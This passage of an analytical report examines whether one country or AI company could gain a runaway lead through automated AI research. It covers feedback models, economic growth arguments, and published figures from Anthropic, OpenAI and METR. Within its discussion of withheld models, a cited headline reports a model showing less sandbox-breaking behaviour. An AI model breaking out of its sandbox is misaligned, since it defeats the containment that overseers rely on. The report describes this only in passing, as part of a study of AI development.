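β measures how much a country learns from using AI, and ρ how much better AI increases use. λ<sub>x</sub> and λ<sub>z</sub> are normally negative, because technology spreads and markets fill up, so each gap would shrink if left alone. The gaps grow without limit if

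β × ρ > λ<sub>x</sub> × λ<sub>z</sub>

This means that learning from use and using what one has learned must together be faster than the spread of knowledge. If λ<sub>x</sub> is positive, better technology widens its own lead, as in Yudkowsky's argument, and if λ<sub>x</sub> is large enough, the gaps can grow without the loop between learning and use. Sytsma therefore concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage.

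Sytsma runs four illustrative cases with the same six-month head start. In one, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of the feedbacks β and ρ is 0.005, which is less than the product of the λs, 0.0625, and the follower catches up. In another, both λs are −0.2 and both feedbacks are 0.9. The products are then 0.81 and 0.04, and the gap keeps widening even though knowledge spreads quickly. The gap also widens in a third case, which has self-improving technology, and in the fourth a moderate gap lasts for the whole 20 years. The outcome therefore depends less on the length of the head start than on the feedbacks that act on it afterwards.

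Hardware can work both ways. A country that is short of chips can't use its AI more widely, which weakens the feedback from use to learning. In Sytsma's case with the moderate gap, the feedbacks multiply to 0.08 against 0.0225, so the leader would run away if it had unlimited hardware. A shortage of hardware prevents this. But a leader with a higher income can also buy more chips, and the shortage then hurts the follower most. The gaps still grow if

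β × μ > λ<sub>x</sub> × (λ<sub>h</sub> + μ)

where μ is how strongly a lead in income turns into a lead in hardware, and λ<sub>h</sub> is how quickly the hardware lead would fade otherwise. The case with the moderate gap fails this test, by 0.01 to 0.015, while the case with feedbacks of 0.9 passes it easily.

This loop is slow. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. A company with a six-month lead can't use it to add capacity before the lead would normally run out, unless it can buy or rent existing capacity.

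The results depend heavily on unknown numbers. Sytsma simulated thousands of combinations, letting β and ρ vary from 0 to 1 because no evidence narrowed the range. The simulations show that both convergence and runaway leads are possible, but not how likely either is. Knowledge also spreads more slowly in the model than it seems to between AI developers. Sytsma's fastest rate closes about a quarter of the quality gap in a year, while Gan's closes about 70%. (The comparison is loose, since Sytsma's gap covers the technology of an entire economy.) At Gan's rate, the values of β and ρ needed for gaps to grow in the case with strong feedbacks would each be about two and a half times as large, but the values used in that case are high enough for the leader to run away anyway.

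The top value for λ<sub>x</sub>, 0.5, is also questionable. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for technology in general, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up to itself. These assumptions give the leader a growth advantage of about 0.5 a year, which would add about 0.5 to the gap each year, since Sytsma measures gaps in logarithms. But Sytsma uses 0.5 as the rate at which the gap compounds, so the gap grows faster in the most explosive simulations than this reasoning supports.

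In Sytsma's model, a follower did much better by acting while the gap was small than by acting more forcefully later. The follower could delay or avoid a lead that grew through use and investment, but could do little about one driven by self-improving AI once the gap was large. The model leaves out accidents and loss of control, and assumes that AI can do every job a person can.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

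Davidson's essay, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), asks whether a leading country could come to produce nearly everything without attacking anyone. Economies have so far grown roughly exponentially, so two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. Davidson argues that this could change if output can buy more AI and robot workers, who produce more output, which buys more workers. Growth would then get faster as an economy got larger:

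output at time t = Y<sub>0</sub> ÷ (1 − k × Y<sub>0</sub> × t)

Y<sub>0</sub> is a country's starting output and k is a constant. Suppose one country starts with 60% of the world's output and another with 40%. Under the formula, the smaller economy has only tripled when the larger one's output becomes infinite. Real economies would reach physical limits first, but by the time they did, the larger one might be producing more than 99% of the total.

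Trade complicates this because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if everyone else had the same AI and traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of global output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through a lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

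No country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade suddenly might reduce output everywhere by two-thirds. Davidson thinks a leader could accept a temporary loss if its economy would soon double at least once a year, or could cut off trade with its rivals gradually.

Davidson finds diffusion a much stronger objection. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. For example, AI would tell German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, and Germany would then have those robots. To outgrow every other country, a government would have to stop its own companies from making these sales. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most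 likely way this would happen is for a group of allies to extend today's chip controls to shut out authoritarian countries.

The commenter in the LessWrong discussion is more confident, and thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it were well ahead in the intelligence explosion and other countries did not attack it or cut off its trade. In the commenter's view, a lead of years would certainly be enough, and a lead of months might be. Davidson objected that suppliers with a near-monopoly could demand a large share of the gains. For example, ASML could refuse to work with the leading AI company, wait six months, and make a deal with the second-place company.

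*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews similar doubts about whether the first country with superintelligent AI could dominate. Some analysts think espionage would soon erase its advantage, and others point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear weapons even from superintelligent AI.

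Davidson also considers a single company. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's compute. Unlike a country, it could easily refuse sales that helped its rivals. But it would also need more than half of the world's factories, machines and other productive capital, which are worth about $400 trillion. If it somehow acquired $1 trillion of this capital, its factories would have to double their own number about nine times before a rival matched its AI. That would take nine months if they doubled every month. Davidson originally expected each doubling to take about a year, but later decided that faster growth was more plausible after a burst of software progress. With only the four-month lead of the earlier example, they would have to double about every two weeks.

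## What developers report about AI-assisted research and unreleased models

If AI-assisted research is already widening anyone's lead, the first signs should appear inside the companies that use it most. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks measure what a model can do but not how much it speeds up development of the next one. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published figures from their own research departments.

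### Anthropic's index and a disputed doubling

In September Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. At AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At AL3, it does large parts of the task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic describes Claude as leading the work at this level. At AL5, no human is involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

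Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own Claude models to rate how much Claude had done.

The share of the work Claude does is also different from the gain in speed. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did all of it instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The slowest remaining step limits how fast research can go. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this step at Anthropic had become human review of the code Claude writes.

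Anthropic separately estimates its pace by scoring its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and comparing the recent rise in scores with the rise before October 2025. In September it published its estimate in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5; a system card is the report on testing and safety that accompanies a model. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times but did not find a sustained doubling. Anthropic raised the estimate to about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

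METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's development was moving at 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

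Whether the true figure reaches two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at a doubling. Days after METR's report, the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gave an estimate of 1.88. Anthropic had refitted the trend 100 times, and 32 of the results were 2 or higher. It still concluded that using the model did not double its pace of research. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that nobody could rule out a doubling from those numbers. He is right about the uncertainty, but the trend reflects every cause of faster progress, while Anthropic's claim was only about AI. If AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, it sped up research by a factor of about 1.7. The day after the release, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold anyway, because the policy also counts acceleration that the company expects from future models.

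METR's estimate is the best available because it comes from outsiders who saw the data. But readers can't check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Infobae, METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

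Staff surveys are much weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably.

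### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September OpenAI announced that, by its own assessment, it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

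By mid-August, OpenAI's research department was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of a coding agent running. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth over $7,000. These figures measure how much AI the researchers used, not how useful its work was.

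OpenAI also had an AI system judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The analysis left out tasks with unclear outcomes, which probably made the agents look better than they were. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. People still chose research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

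The technology writer Ramez Naam, however, read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). His reading is hard to reconcile with the rising success rates unless the two sets of results cover different tasks. Even if the success rates are right, they don't show that OpenAI's models are improving faster. For example, researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since January 2025, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal.

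### When acceleration sustains itself

A company can double its pace with the help of AI and still be far from a runaway lead, because its chips and staff are growing too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask what would happen if those inputs stopped growing. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI alone would be enough to keep progress getting faster. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

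return to research × extra research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

The first quantity, the return to research, is the percentage improvement in algorithms that a company eventually gets from 1% more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much more research a company can do with a model that is one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how many points a model gains from more efficient algorithms, which they estimate at about 0.065 points for a 1% gain in efficiency.

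With these values, the product exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15%. A one-point improvement would then lead to better algorithms, which would produce another full point, and so on, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction.

For the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, each point of progress generates only 0.56 of another, so the successive gains shrink and add up to about 2.3 points in total.

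The engineers probably overestimated their gain, and engineering is only part of research, so the true average may be below 9%. But the effect also seems to have grown, and the latest models may add more than the average. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their estimate also predates METR's report on Anthropic. (Cunningham works at METR, so the two aren't fully independent.)

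The 15% threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9% estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that counts every stage of training and finds that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, instead of three. Using that figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% estimate exceeds. A faster rise in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that research effort is now more than tripling each year.

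The condition could also hold for a while and then fail. AI might quickly improve the parts of training that are easy to test, leaving progress dependent on the parts that still need people, data or large experiments. Many past algorithmic improvements have helped large models more than small ones. If AI's discoveries do the same, a company would need more training compute to benefit from them, and the developer with the most chips would gain most. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

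### A speed-up that rivals may share

Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in skill between companies could become large gaps in capability. But their condition describes a single system improving itself and doesn't account for rivals. A lead grows only if the leader speeds up more than its followers, and much of the recent acceleration has been shared across the industry. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which several developers built within months of one another. Coding agents have also spread, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell theirs to anyone who can pay in the countries they serve.

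Released models offer a rough test of Anthropic's acceleration. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's best model led Anthropic's by 1.2 points on the Epoch index. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points. If Anthropic had improved at 1.9 times the average rate of 14 points a year while OpenAI kept to the average, Anthropic would have gained about 7 points on OpenAI in those seven months, but it gained none. Either OpenAI sped up about as much, or most of Anthropic's acceleration had not yet reached its released models.

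Google was also still competing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index in November. Anthropic doesn't seem to have thought its lead was secure. In June, according to The Next Web, it argued that a pause by one developer alone would only change who leads.

The companies' own figures can't be compared, because nobody can convert Anthropic's 26% into OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays. Anthropic borrowed Epoch AI's scale of how independently AI works, while OpenAI borrowed its list of research activities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that companies could share, such as the proportion of research spending that goes on capital instead of labour. For now, outsiders depend on what *When AI Builds AI*, a report from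 the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls "patchy, voluntary releases".

Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek have no well-known equivalent of either company's figures. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, but that report was about whether AI agents might cause harm inside a company. Without comparable numbers, outsiders would not know if a follower's research were speeding up more than the leader's.

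### How long the best models stay inside

Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer when its unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on released models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying rate of progress had not changed. Rivals' positions could also look different if their internal models were public.

Published dates give some idea of how long companies use a model before the public can. Anthropic polled 130 research staff about Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, according to gentic.news, a site that summarised Anthropic's June essay. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model in April. The public first got a model of that class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

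| Model | Early sign of it inside the company | General access | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff poll, March 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | At least 2.3 to 3.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Training experiments, around 20 July 2026 | From 3 September 2026 | About 1.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | End of training, August or September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, around 9 November 2026 | 1.3 to 3.3 |

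The three rows measure slightly different things. Anthropic's staff may have had Mythos Preview well before the poll, so the actual delay could be longer. The figure for Astra could be too high or too low, because OpenAI was still training the model in July but may have started training it earlier. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of what METR's report calls Model 3, and the version METR tested was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

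A delay of one and a half to just over three months before release is much shorter than the seven months OpenAI held GPT-4. If models improve by 14 points a year, that delay amounts to about 2 to 4 points, or 4 to 8 at twice that rate. The hidden part of a lead can therefore be larger than the 2 points that publicly separated Astra from Fable 5.1.

If two rivals both hold their models back for two months, the gap between their public models is about the same as the real gap. The delay matters more when the follower releases its models immediately. An open-weight developer that seems six or seven months behind would be about seven to ten months behind the models that Anthropic's own researchers use. Anthropic had also finished training its next model, Model 4, in September or October, before it released Mythos 5.2.

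### What withholding keeps from rivals

Between April and June, competitors without access to Mythos Preview couldn't distil it, but they knew that such a model was possible. Withholding a model after announcing it therefore delays distillation much more than it delays independent attempts to match the model.

Releasing a model with restrictions also blocks some copying. When Claude Fable 5.2 refuses a high-risk request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Someone trying to copy Fable's hacking skills would therefore mostly collect answers from the older Opus 4.8. Distillers, like other customers, still get Fable's own answers in other subjects, such as mathematics and ordinary programming.

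Both companies justify these limits by the harm the models could do. Mythos Preview's hacking ability had alarmed many people. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, found 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test. OpenAI tightened security around Astra on 7 August after early evidence that the model might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety rules. In November, OpenAI limited a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. In testing, that model had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

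The pattern of restrictions suggests that companies are sincere about their safety reasons, even though those reasons are convenient for companies that also want to keep rivals from copying them. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly restrict cybersecurity and biology, and sell the same models for nearly everything else. A company using safety as a pretext to protect its lead would have more reason to hold back general reasoning and programming, which help most in building the next model.

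Commercial and safety motives are harder to separate when a company hides its research methods. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for removing so much from METR's report. The details were commercially valuable, and they might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the dangers worse. Anthropic would remove the same passages for either reason. But competitors could still learn from the published version that heavy use of AI had probably made Anthropic's research much faster and that training compute hadn't grown unusually quickly. That may be enough to persuade them to invest in the same approach.

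Safety rules can also limit what a developer gains from a model it withholds. After the restrictions of 7 August, OpenAI's researchers could run Astra, the strongest model the company had built, only in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of the freed computing power to weaker models, and OpenAI reports that the total hardly changed.
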